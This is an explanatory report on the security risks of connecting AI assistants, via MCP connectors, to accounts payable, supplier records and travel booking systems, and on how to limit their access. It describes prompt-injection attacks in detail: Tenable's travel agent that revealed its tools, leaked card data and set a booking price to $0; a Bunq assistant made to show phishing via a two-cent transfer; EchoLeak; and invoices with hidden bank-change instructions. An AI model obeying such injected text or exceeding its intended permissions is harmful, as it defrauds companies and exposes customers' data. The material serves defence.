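# Security and supplier connection risks when AI assistants access corporate finance and travel systems

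## What is the assistant connected to, and what can it do there?

An AI assistant for corporate finance and travel is a program built on a language model that can operate other software as well as answer questions. An employee types a request, and the assistant looks up an expense claim, books a flight or prepares a payment to a supplier. In 2025 and 2026, makers of accounting, expense and travel software began selling ready-made links between these assistants and their products. The links save clerical work but create a security problem, because the assistant reads invoices, emails and hotel descriptions that outsiders wrote while it has access to systems that hold money, bank details and records of staff movements.

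### The systems behind a trip and an invoice

Companies manage business travel through a travel and expense platform, which holds their travel policy (fare limits, hotel caps, who may fly business class), bookings, expense claims and approvals. The platform gets seats and rooms from a travel agency or directly from the reservation systems of airlines and hotels, and the company usually pays with a corporate card. Some of these cards are virtual, which means they are numbers issued by a card company with limits on amount, merchant or time.

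Supplier bills go through the accounting system, which records what the company owns and owes. Vendors often sell it as part of a larger enterprise resource planning (ERP) suite that also covers purchasing and stock. The accounts payable function receives, checks and pays suppliers' invoices. It relies on the supplier master file, the company's authoritative record of its suppliers and their bank accounts. The account number for a payment normally comes from that file, so a single false entry for a supplier can divert every later payment meant for it.

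In a three-way match, an accounts payable clerk or program compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of receipt before the company pays. If the company ordered 40 chairs and the warehouse logged 40, an invoice for 50 fails the match. The match checks what the company bought and at what price, but not whose bank account will receive the money, so a genuine invoice with a false account number can pass. Many bills for services also have no delivery record to match.

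Segregation of duties closes some of that gap. It splits a transaction among people so that no one can create, approve and pay it alone. For example, one employee enters the supplier, a second approves the invoice, and a third releases the payment. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and an outsider has to fool more than one person. An assistant that works for all three employees, or has permission to do all three steps itself, weakens the control even though the written rule stays the same.

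In an invented but ordinary example, a company of a few hundred people has its suppliers email invoices to a shared mailbox. It gives an assistant four jobs: reading that mailbox, looking up suppliers in the master file, drafting payments for accounts payable to release, and booking travel for staff. Real companies already use assistants in similar ways. Microsoft reports that Farmlands Cooperative, a farmer-owned rural supplier in New Zealand, uses the Procurement Agent in Microsoft's ERP suite to read supplier emails, summarise the changes suppliers request for staff to approve, and draft follow-ups on late orders. Microsoft says the product automates half of the cooperative's email traffic on purchase orders.

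### One request, from the employee to the airline

An employee of the example company signs in to the assistant's application with her company account and types "book my trip to Madrid on Tuesday, within policy". The application sends her sentence to the language model with a list of tools. A tool is one operation that the assistant can call, such as "search flights" or "update booking". The model produces only text, some of which is a structured request to call a tool with certain details filled in. It has no password and cannot reach the airline, so the application carries out the request. The application also keeps the access token, a digital pass that proves to other systems on whose behalf it is making the call.

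The call goes next to a connector, the software that exposes a company system to the assistant as a set of tools. The connector checks the token and passes the request to the travel and expense platform. The token may identify the employee, giving the assistant delegated access with her permissions, or it may identify a service account that belongs to the assistant. That choice largely determines how much access the assistant has.

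TripGain's *From Prompts to Action* (2026), a guide from a travel software vendor, describes how the model, connector and platform divide the work. The model interprets the request, the connector makes the platform's functions available, and the platform applies the travel policy and the user's permissions before making the booking. In the guide's example, the platform rejects a fare above the limit or sends it to a manager, regardless of the model's request. The platform can check only whether the company allows a trip, not whether the employee wanted it, so a flight to the wrong city passes if the fare is within the limit.

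The platform, or the travel agency behind it, then places the booking with the airline under its own contract and login, and charges the company's card. The airline sees an ordinary corporate booking. A confirmation, fare conditions and perhaps a hotel's description of itself then come back through the connector and into the model's input. The platform's rules check the fares and dates in outgoing requests, but not the wording of what comes back.

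### The Model Context Protocol

Connectors used to be custom-built for each pairing of an assistant with a company system. Many now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. In the MCP specification, the host is the AI application that the employee uses, and an MCP server is a connector that follows the standard. The host contains one client for each server, and that client carries messages between the host and the server.

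The host does most of the security work. Under the Model Context Protocol architecture, it controls which connections to allow, handles the user's consent, and keeps the full conversation, sending each server only the part it needs. This isolates the connected systems from one another, so the travel connector cannot read what passes through the accounting connector. The isolation does not extend inside the host, where information and tools from all the connectors are available to the same model. In the example company, the model that reads the text of an emailed invoice also has access to the tool that drafts payments.

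The model also chooses which tools to use. The standard's page on tools, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls them "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the request. The page recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. The specification tells hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but notes that the protocol cannot enforce this. Two companies can therefore both exchange MCP messages correctly even if one asks an employee before each payment draft and the other never does.

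The standard has spread quickly. Its maintainers' release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with it. This figure indicates developer activity rather than the number of connected companies, because automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly. The July version puts the tool's name in the header of each request, where a company's network gateway can read it and allow or block the call.

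### Why text from a supplier can act as an instruction

An indirect prompt injection attack places instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company. Anyone who can email the shared mailbox can get text to the example company's assistant, and so can a hotel that writes its own description. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiting system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the system to approve him, and the model treats that line as an instruction instead of as part of the data the recruiter supplied.

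Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers largely fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database can never run the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard. It receives the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it.

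Developers label parts of that stream as the user's words or a tool's output. These labels help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they don't create a hard security boundary. Research on the inner workings of models suggests why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker largely by how a passage sounds, and that this overrides the label when the two conflict. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed the first formal measure of how well models make that separation, and no model they tested scored high. Those models are now old, but current ones still receive everything as a single stream of text.

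David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He recommends that designers treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. On that view, the useful thing to know about an assistant is what it has the authority to do.

### Reading, drafting and executing

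A reading tool, such as "read invoice", does not change the company's books, but it can expose private data and it brings text written by outsiders into the conversation. A drafting tool prepares something that takes effect only when a person releases it, such as a payment proposal or an unsubmitted expense report. An executing tool takes effect at once, as when the assistant buys a ticket. A tool's name may not show which kind it is. For example, "update supplier record" can redirect payments if the record includes the supplier's bank account and nobody reviews the change.

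MCP lets the maker of a connector label each tool as read-only or destructive. According to the maintainers' March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these labels are only hints, and a connector can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The standard treats an unlabelled tool as destructive by default, but many connectors ship without labels and applications differ in how strictly they apply that default. The post's point about combined tools matters more for a finance department. Users combine tools from several connectors in one session, so the risk depends on the combination, and a mailbox reader and a payment tool may each look harmless when reviewed separately.

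Accounting products already give assistants extensive write access. The first connector for Microsoft's Dynamics 365 ERP suite had 13 fixed tools, which Microsoft's slides list by business task, such as "find approved vendors," "match invoice" and "submit invoice to workflow." Microsoft is retiring that version during 2026. Its replacement can create, read, update and delete records, open forms and press the buttons on them, so it can do nearly anything a user could do on screen. The assistant acts under a user's identity, and that user's security role limits what it can do. The connector also leaves out some administrative pages, including those for assigning roles and configuring segregation of duties. Auditors could tell what an assistant might do from the old connector's tool list, but with the new one they have to study the user's security role.

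Microsoft's Finance Agent, which works with accounts payable over MCP, can also update vendor information, according to Microsoft's *Connect Finance Agent to Enterprise Resource Planning*.

Oracle announced a comparable service for its NetSuite accounting suite in October 2025. Its standard tools can retrieve, create and update records, run reports and saved searches, and send custom queries to the database. Users see only the tools for which their role has the matching permissions. According to Oracle's *Required Features and Permissions*, the connector does not run for anyone signed in as administrator or with a role that has full permissions. Oracle says this is because someone could compromise the connected AI application.

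Travel vendors have moved more unevenly. Navan (2026), a travel and expense company, launched a read-only MCP connector on 2 July for questions about spending, bookings and policy. It announced that write tools would follow, including tools for approving out-of-pocket expenses and changing travel policy. Navan also offers confirmed bookings inside Google's Gemini assistant, so not all of its connections are read-only. Customers also combine the connector with other software. *Why Navan’s MCP is built for travel’s agentic AI era* (Twig, 2026) lists reconciliation with accounting ledgers such as NetSuite among the uses. An assistant can therefore use data from a read-only travel connector in a session where another connector writes.

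SAP Concur, another large travel and expense platform, allows more. *SAP Concur expands ai tools for travel and expense management* (Hospitality.today, October 2025) reported that Concur's booking assistant was generally available. According to SAP Concur's *SAP Showcases New AI, Integrated Travel and Expense Enhancements, and Global Partnerships* (2026), employees can create and submit expense reports and book travel from within Microsoft 365 Copilot. A newer product that assembles the whole expense report, for the employee to review and submit, was at that point open only to early adopters. The company also planned an early-adopter release of a function that turns an uploaded policy document into travel rules. This function and Navan's announced tool for changing policy matter for the example of the employee's trip to Madrid, where the platform's policy check held regardless of what the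 model requested. That check will hold only as long as neither the assistant nor a document given to it can rewrite the policy.

Other firms sell connectors to platforms they do not own. CData's *Connect Anthropic Claude to live SAP Concur data, securely* advertises a connector that can write data as well as query it, limited to the operations the customer approves. PhocusWire reported that Vibe, which supplies booking technology to travel agencies, has launched an MCP server that lets travellers search, book and pay from ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot.

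### How widely companies use them

Most figures on adoption come from the travel side, where interest exceeds use. The Global Business Travel Association (GBTA) surveyed 269 travel buyers, the managers who run companies' travel programmes, in North America and Europe. GBTA says the online survey ran from 10 to 23 March 2026. GBTA's *Innovation and the Perfect Business Trip* (2026) reports that 58% of the 218 buyers who answered the questions on AI said it had made little or no difference to their programme so far. The Business Travel Magazine (2026), which also reported this result, names the research partners as Spotnana, Marriott and Direct Travel, all of which sell travel or travel technology.

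Buyers' comfort depends heavily on what the assistant does. Hospitality.today's *Corporate buyers want AI to recommend hotels, not book them* (2026) took these figures from the same study:

| What the AI does | Buyers comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Recommends flights and hotels at negotiated rates | 95% |
| Generates reports | 92% |
| Executes a change or cancellation | 62% |
| Rebooks on its own during a disruption | 57% |

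With about 200 responses, the five-point difference between the last two rows could be sampling error. The drop of about 30 points between reporting and executing is too large for that, although a majority still accepts execution.

*BTN's 2026 Corporate Travel AI Survey*, from Business Travel News, found that about three-quarters of responding companies use AI somewhere in travel management, but 38% of all respondents were only exploring or testing it and 28% used it in some processes. This fits the GBTA result that many companies have tried AI but few have rebuilt a programme around it. Travellers seem readier than their managers. Cyprus Mail reports that in a survey sponsored by Navan and the travel publisher Skift, 76% of business travellers said they trust AI with standard travel and expense tasks, up from 59% two years before. The survey collected 1,798 responses in the United States,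 Britain, France and Germany in August 2025, 929 of them from travellers and the rest from travel and finance managers. The trust figure measures an attitude and is more than a year old, and Navan sells the product in question. The same survey found that 29% of organisations still processed expenses by hand, up from 23% two years earlier.

None of these numbers measures how many companies let an assistant access supplier records or draft payments, and managers cannot report tools that employees connect without approval. The public evidence on accounts payable is limited to what vendors offer and individual cases such as Farmlands, where staff still approve the changes that suppliers request.

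## How much access should the assistant have?

An assistant should have only the access its current task needs. Security engineers call this rule least privilege and have long applied it to staff and ordinary software. It is harder to apply to an assistant because the model chooses its tools as it works, so nobody can list in advance exactly what access a request will need. The easiest way to make every request work is to give the assistant full access at the start.

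### Three ways to give too much

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, defines "excessive agency" as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused that output (*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*). The same wrong payment can result whether the model produces a false supplier number by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it.

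OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An assistant has excessive functionality when it has tools its job doesn't require. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an assistant to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. The example company would make the same mistake if it gave its assistant access to the invoice mailbox through a connector that can also send mail.

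Permissions are excessive when the account behind a tool can do more than the tool needs. A supplier lookup tool might sign in to the accounting system with an account that can also edit the master file. The employee sees only a search, but a flaw in the connector could expose the editing rights. Autonomy is excessive when the assistant can take a high-impact action, such as releasing a payment, without an independent check.

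A company can often stop an attack by restricting just one of three things: the assistant's functions, its permissions or its ability to act without approval. In an example from OWASP, a malicious message tricks an assistant that summarises a user's email into forwarding private mail to the attacker. A connector with no sending function would prevent this, as would a read-only login to the mail service. Requiring the user to press "send" on each message would also work, provided the user reads it first.

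Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity said expert judgement and the record of real incidents agreed most clearly on this risk. Zenity, a security company, backs the project and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

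### Why the permission check passes

The systems behind the assistant check permissions, but those checks can pass even when someone is misusing the assistant. The classic explanation is *The Confused Deputy*, in which the programmer Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so it had permission to write to any file there. Users could also tell it which file to use for debugging output.

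Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that was allowed to write to the system folder where the company kept its billing file. A user gave the compiler that file's name as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The user had no permission to change the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

The compiler had two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and its request to the operating system did not specify which set to use. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues (2003) concluded that a system can prevent confused deputies only if programs must select which authority to use each time they access something.

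An assistant in a finance department is in the compiler's position. Suppose a line in a supplier's email leads the example company's assistant to call "update supplier record" with a new bank account. The accounting system makes the change because the request is correctly formed and has a valid token from an account that may edit suppliers. The system has no information about whether any employee wanted this edit.

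Hardy's compiler was also easier to fix. Its programmers knew which file name came from the user and could have made the compiler open that file with the user's permissions. When a language model makes a tool call, there is no reliable record of whether it is following the employee's instructions or the supplier's. The company therefore has to set the assistant's access limits outside the model.

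MCP's documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack in which someone gains access without the user's consent by exploiting a connector that acts as a proxy for another service.

### The $0 trip

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a December 2025 test of a travel assistant whose limits were only in its written instructions. The company, which sells security products, including one for AI systems, built the assistant with Copilot Studio and then attacked it. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building assistants without writing code, so employees with no software training can use it.

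The assistant handled customers' bookings with no human involved. Tenable stored the bookings, which contained fake names and card details, in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. The assistant had separate tools for creating a booking, retrieving one, and updating one when a customer changed the dates or the number of guests. It could also look up prices for extras such as a spa day. Its written instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking, according to KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*.

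The researchers typed to the assistant directly, as a customer would. At first it refused to reveal which tools it had. When they rephrased the request using a known prompt injection technique, it listed them all.

Tenable then asked for bookings 23 to 25 and received the card details for each one. It had chosen a tool that retrieves a single record, expecting that customers would see only one booking at a time. The assistant called the tool once for each number and put the results in one reply. Tenable says a plain request was enough. Nothing limited the number of calls or checked that the person asking owned the bookings.

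The update tool made the free trip possible. Tenable had provided it for changing dates and guests, but it could write to every field in the record, including the price. The researchers told the assistant to change the price, which fell from $1,000 to $0.

This demonstration used one assistant, built by the people who attacked it, so it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed. The attacker typed directly to the assistant, so the demonstration gives little indication of how the assistant would treat instructions hidden in a hotel's description. A careful company would not keep full card details in the same list as its bookings. Still, the faults in access did not depend on the model. A better model might have refused more often, but the update tool would still have accepted a price of zero from anyone who got past the model.

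### Whose account should the assistant use?

If the assistant uses one service account for a whole department, that account needs enough access to handle everyone's requests, and each employee can then use all of that access through the assistant. OWASP describes a tool that is meant to read only the current user's documents but signs in with an account that can open everyone's. In the example company, a junior clerk could ask the assistant about the finance director's travel plans and get information that the travel platform wouldn't show the clerk directly.

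With delegated access, the platform limits the assistant to the permissions of the clerk it is working for. If someone deceives the assistant, it can do no more damage than she could have done herself. OWASP recommends delegated access with the minimum privileges necessary.

The two arrangements also leave different gaps in the audit log. With a service account, the accounting system records that the assistant changed a supplier, but not which employee asked for the change. To find out, an investigator has to match the entry with the assistant's chat history, if the company kept it. With delegated access, the log may show the employee's name even when the assistant made the change. The employee could then be blamed for a change she never saw, or falsely deny requesting one.

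A useful log names both the user and the assistant. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends recording every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. It reports that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational details.

Delegated access can still be too broad when the user is senior. Suppose the finance director can add suppliers, approve invoices, release payments and read everyone's expenses. If she asks for a summary of overdue invoices, the assistant has all of those powers while it reads text written by suppliers. The company gave her those powers because it trusted her judgement, but the assistant holds them without having her judgement.

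The NSA describes a real case of this kind involving GitHub, a service where programmers store code in public and private collections. Users gave GitHub's MCP connector blanket access to act for them. Malicious or compromised tools could then read code from a private collection and publish it in a public one. The users had the right to do both, so checking their permissions would not have revealed a problem. Oracle avoids the most extreme version of this problem by refusing to run its NetSuite connector for administrators, but a finance director can have dangerous permissions without being an administrator.

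It is safest to give the assistant only the permissions that the user already has and the task requires. Delegated access limits the assistant to the user's permissions, so the company has to restrict the access token further for each task.

A service account makes sense for jobs that run when no user is signed in to delegate access, such as checking the invoice mailbox overnight. The company can make that account safe enough by allowing it only to read that mailbox.

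### One assistant in several roles

Suppose the example company splits payment duties among a clerk who enters suppliers, a manager who approves invoices and a treasurer who releases payments. If it gives the assistant one service account with all three roles, an attacker can complete a fraud by deceiving the assistant alone. An auditor has a fair chance of spotting this arrangement, because one account visibly has roles that company policy requires to be separate.

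Delegated access makes the problem harder to see. The assistant works for the clerk with the clerk's permissions, then for the manager and the treasurer with theirs. No account has conflicting roles, and the log shows three different employees, but the same model has processed the same invoice each time. If a false statement in the invoice caused an error when the clerk was entering the supplier, it may well cause the same error when the manager asks the assistant whether everything looks in order. Dividing the work among three people was useful because they were unlikely to make the same mistake, and that is no longer true if all three rely on the assistant's summary.

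The company can restore some of the separation by never giving one session the tools for more than one of these steps. It should also have at least one of the three people work from evidence the assistant didn't supply. For example, the treasurer could open the supplier's entry in the master file herself and check when the bank account last changed.

### How to reduce the access

The company can start by separating tools that read data from tools that write it. For example, it can split a general "manage supplier" tool into "find supplier" and "request supplier change", and give most sessions only the first. OWASP also advises against open-ended tools, such as one that can run any command on a computer. Microsoft's newer Dynamics connector raises a similar concern in accounting because it can operate nearly any form the user can open. Removing the write tools stops the assistant from changing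 records, but it can still disclose whatever it can read.

If the assistant needs write access, the next step is to restrict which fields it can change. Tenable recommends limiting updates to specific values or fields, even if the company has to split up its data to do so. In Tenable's test, a "change dates" tool could have accepted only a booking number and two dates. The booking system would then have calculated the price, so the model could not have submitted a price of zero. The company can't use a field limit to check whether the new dates are the ones the traveller wanted.

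The server then has to check who owns each record. When the assistant requests booking 24, the travel platform takes the user's identity from the verified token, looks up who owns the booking and refuses the request if the user isn't the owner. The identity must not come from the model or the conversation, because an attacker can type another customer's name. With this check, a customer who owned only booking 23 and asked for 23 to 25 would have received one booking and two refusals.

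Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises that connectors should make handles, the reference numbers they issue for things like shopping carts and workflows, hard to guess. Connectors should also tie each handle to the authenticated user, and must never treat knowing a handle as proof of identity. OWASP's general rule is that the systems behind the assistant should check every request and decide whether the action is allowed, instead of relying on the model.

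Tokens should be narrow and short-lived. A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "read invoices" or "draft payments". An assistant answering a question about an invoice needs only the first. If it later has to draft a payment, the connector can reject the call and identify the missing scope, and the employee can decide whether to grant it. A token that expires within minutes also limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy.

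Finally, the company needs to be able to revoke access quickly, which is much easier if each job has its own credential. Model Context Protocol's guidance notes that revoking a single token with full access disrupts every workflow that uses it, which gives staff a reason to hesitate when they need to act quickly. The company also has to cancel the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the application uses to get new access tokens. Revocation stops further calls but doesn't reverse a payment the bank has already sent.

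OWASP also recommends logging activity and limiting the number of calls, but says these measures reduce the damage without preventing the problem. In Tenable's test, a limit on lookups would have slowed someone collecting card details and given the company more time to notice.

### What MCP requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision, gives connector makers a standard way to handle tokens but makes authorization optional, so a connector can accept requests from anyone who can reach it and still follow the standard. If a connector works over the web and supports authorization, it should use the official method, which builds on OAuth, a widely used system that lets one application act for a user in another without learning the user's password. A connector that runs on the user's computer and exchanges messages with the assistant locally should instead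 get its credentials from that computer.

In technical standards, "must" marks a binding rule and "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The binding rules for connectors that use the official method mostly concern where a token is valid. The assistant's application must name the connector it wants a token for, a rule that Model Context Protocol (2025) already contained. The connector must reject any token that the login service issued for somewhere else. It also must not forward the token it receives to the system behind it, and must use a separate token for that system. In the example company, these rules stop anyone from using the travel connector's token to access the accounting connector.

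Other binding rules protect the login itself. When a login service identifies itself in its reply, the application must compare that identity with the one it recorded at the start, so that a hostile service cannot impersonate an honest one. This matters because a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and one application, and can span several organisations, as Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

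The rules on how much access an assistant gets are weaker. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them. Applications should request only the scopes (permissions) they need, and connectors should state which scopes a request requires. If a connector doesn't state them, the application should ask for every scope on the connector's published list. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose application doesn't know enough about accounting or travel to choose, so the login service and the user should decide on the consent screen. If a connector publishes every scope but doesn't state which ones a request requires, the assistant can get full access at the first login if the employee clicks "allow". The security guidance names publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

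Scopes can also build up during use. When an assistant needs an extra permission, its application should request a new token with the old scopes plus the new one, so that earlier work doesn't break. An assistant that started the day with "read invoices" may also have "draft payments" and "update suppliers" by the afternoon. The company can prevent this by starting each task with a new token that has only the permissions it needs.

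Whoever builds the connector must make the decisions that matter most to a finance department, because the specification leaves them open. It does not define what "draft payments" permits, which fields a tool may change or how a server should check that a booking belongs to the person asking. Connectors must not return data to unauthorised parties, but their builders have to work out how to prevent this. According to the security guidance, a scope in a token is not enough, and the server still needs its own authorisation logic.

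The NSA made related criticisms in May, when the November 2025 version was current. It found that many implementations had no authentication and that MCP had no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the July revision as "hardening authorization", and the login rules support that description. However, authorization is still optional, so customers can learn almost nothing about what a connector will let an assistant do from a vendor's statement that it supports MCP.

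### Permissions for the example company

The table shows one way to apply least privilege to the assistant's four jobs in the example company.

| Task | Account | Tools it needs | Tools it must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Service account limited to this mailbox | List messages; read a message; read an attachment | Send, forward or delete mail; change mailbox rules; open other mailboxes |
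| Look up a supplier | The accounts payable employee who asks | Find supplier; read status and contact details; check whether an account number matches the one on file | Create a supplier; change bank or contact details; export the master file |
| Draft a payment | The accounts payable employee who asks | Read the purchase order and receipt; draft a payment from a supplier number, invoice number and amount | Enter a bank account; approve an invoice; release a payment; change approval limits |
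| Book travel | The employee who is travelling | Search flights and hotels; read the policy; book or change her own trip | Set a price; read or change another person's trip; approve an exception; edit the policy |

The most valuable restriction is that the payment tool has no bank account field. The accounting system fills in the account from the master file, so an assistant misled by a false number on an invoice cannot enter it in a payment. Similarly, when an employee asks about an account number, the supplier lookup returns only "match" or "no match", so the assistant never sees the full number on file and cannot reveal it.

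These limits work only if the company keeps the tasks in separate sessions. If one session has the tools from all four rows, a supplier's email can influence the model while it is able to draft payments and book flights. The company still has to transfer each invoice's details from the mailbox task to the payment task, but it should transfer only a few fixed fields, such as the invoice number and the amount.

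The table doesn't prevent every loss. A deceived assistant could still draft a payment for the wrong amount to a real supplier or book a flight nobody wanted, so the company needs spending limits and human review for those cases.

### What narrow access costs

An assistant with so few tools may not be worth paying for, because it can't handle requests its designers didn't foresee. For example, if the company reorganises its departments and a clerk needs to move 40 invoices to a new budget code, the assistant in the table can't help her. Microsoft's newer Dynamics connector allows a much wider range of such requests.

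Permission requests also take time and attention. According to Model Context Protocol's guidance, users turn down consent screens that list too many permissions, but asking for one at a time constantly interrupts them. The guidance recommends granting the permissions for the current operation together with related ones that people commonly use alongside it. This compromise is sensible for reading an invoice and its purchase order, but it would be a bad one for approving an invoice and paying it, even though people commonly do those one after the other too.

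However, many of the restrictions in the table don't make the employee's work any harder. A traveller doesn't need to set the price of her own flight, and a clerk drafting a payment doesn't need to type an account number that the company already has. An assistant can also save a lot of work without making the final decision. Farmlands' staff still approve suppliers' changes, yet Microsoft says the company saves much of the email work. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the assistant's reading and preparation.

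Limiting the assistant to draft bookings is a greater drawback when speed matters. If an airline cancels a flight at two in the morning, a draft that waits for a manager's approval is not much use to the stranded traveller. The company could add one tool that rebooks an existing trip on the same route, below a set fare. This would give the traveller most of the benefit of general booking access while giving an attacker very little to exploit.

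Government security agencies recommend expanding access gradually. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on 1 May with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. As TechInformed reports, the agencies warn against giving AI systems broad or unrestricted access and advise organisations to begin with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For the example company, that could mean starting with invoice questions and flight searches, then using the log of refused calls to see which other tools employees need. Adding a tool later is easier than removing one that staff have built their routines around.

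## How can supplier data give the assistant instructions?

Supplier data is any content that a supplier, or someone posing as one, can write. Companies can't do without it, because they need to read invoices to pay them and hotel descriptions to choose a hotel. Any field that an outsider can fill in and the assistant reads could contain injected instructions.

### Where outsiders can write

The table lists the main channels in finance and travel. The last column matters most because the assistant's next step usually determines which tools it has while reading the outsider's text.

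| Channel | Who can write there | What the assistant usually does next |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, including notes fields and hidden text | Any supplier, or anyone who knows the invoice address | Extracts the amount, looks for the purchase order, drafts a payment |
| Emails and calendar invitations | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Summarises the message, drafts a reply, looks up the supplier |
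| Payment references | Anyone who can send the company money | Lists transactions, matches a receipt to an open bill |
| Imported spreadsheets | Whoever made the file or last edited it | Compares figures, writes formulas |
| Supplier portals | Registered suppliers, or anyone who has taken over a supplier's login | Answers a query, compares offers, updates the supplier's record |
| Hotel descriptions | The hotel, or a firm that distributes its rooms | Ranks hotels, recommends or books one |
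| Hotel reviews | Guests, or people posing as guests | Summarises opinions, adjusts its recommendation |

A supplier can hide text in an invoice by writing it in white on a white background or by putting it in a part of the PDF file that never appears on the page. *Prompt injection în companie*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech.ro, points out that a person and a program may therefore get different versions of the same document. *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, by Eftsure, a company that sells payment checks, describes a hypothetical invoice that looks genuine but whose notes field contains instructions for the assistant to change the supplier's bank account and pay quickly.

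An attacker can put instructions in plain visible text. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected injected instructions from live websites for a March 2026 report. Visible text was the most common method, at 37.8%. In two of the team's examples, the text was in the page footer, which few visitors read. The payment terms at the bottom of an invoice would work just as well, and if the assistant processes invoices overnight, there may be nobody reading them.

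An attack by email doesn't require the employee's cooperation either. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may work even if the user has typed nothing. The example company's overnight check of its invoice mailbox is exposed to such an attack because it starts on a schedule and reads whatever has arrived.

A message sent through a supplier portal may be unsafe even though the login shows the company whose account wrote it. A registered supplier may be dishonest, or a criminal may have stolen its password. Email authentication, which checks that a message came from the domain it claims, has the same limit. PowerDMARC, a company that sells it, acknowledges that the check doesn't inspect a message's content or stop injection.

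Hotels have a commercial reason to try this. Unit 42 found hidden instructions on a Costa Rican spa's website for AI systems to write only favourable things about the spa and rate it above its competitors. If a hotel put similar text in the description it supplies to booking platforms, the example company's assistant might recommend the hotel to every traveller going to that city. These bookings would comply with the travel policy as long as the room cost less than the cap.

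When an employee copies a supplier's brochure into the company's internal knowledge base, the assistant may later find it there next to the company's own policies. Copying the brochure does not make its text any more trustworthy.

### A different action, a false value or a leak

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant's work as a loop, in which the result of each tool call is added to the model's input before the model generates the next call. Each call consists of a tool's name and its parameters, which are the values the tool will use. An outsider's text enters the input with the results, so it can affect the choice of tool or the parameters in any later call.

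If the text changes which tool the model names, the assistant takes a different action. For example, an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the assistant also calls "update supplier record". An investigator with a good log can recognise this fairly easily, because the employee didn't ask for an edit.

If the text changes a parameter, the assistant takes the right action with a false value. For example, an employee asks for a draft payment for a €4,800 invoice, and the assistant calls "draft payment" with an amount of €8,400. The log shows the tool the employee wanted. The accounting system can catch the error by comparing the draft with the purchase order, but if there is no purchase order, someone has to check the draft against the invoice.

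Having the assistant ignore what it reads can't prevent false values, because the amount has to come from the invoice. Wang and colleagues call such work "context-dependent", meaning that the assistant has permission to decide what to do based on what it finds along the way. They concluded that many defences look effective only because the usual tests leave out such tasks.

An attack can also send data out of the company if the assistant has access to private information and a way to send it out, such as an email, an upload or a web address that the application opens. In Playtech.ro's invented example, a supplier's offer states that checking compatibility requires gathering the company's existing contracts. A purchasing assistant could mistake this for a normal step in comparing offers. Collard's *Beware the poisoned prompt* describes EchoLeak, a real vulnerability of this type in AI office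 software. Hidden instructions in an email could extract documents without the user clicking on anything.

Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025. In 30 of them, the attacks were meant to corrupt what the system does, through either different actions or false values. Attacks in four papers were meant to extract data, and those in two were meant to stop the system working. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and criminals may have other priorities.

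### The two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer

Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, tested the assistant.

The attacker only had to transfer €0.02 to the customer's account with instructions in the description field, without using malware or accessing the customer's phone. When the customer opened the app and asked for a routine overview of recent transactions, the app fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and passed them to the model. The model followed the instructions, and the assistant showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm their identity again.

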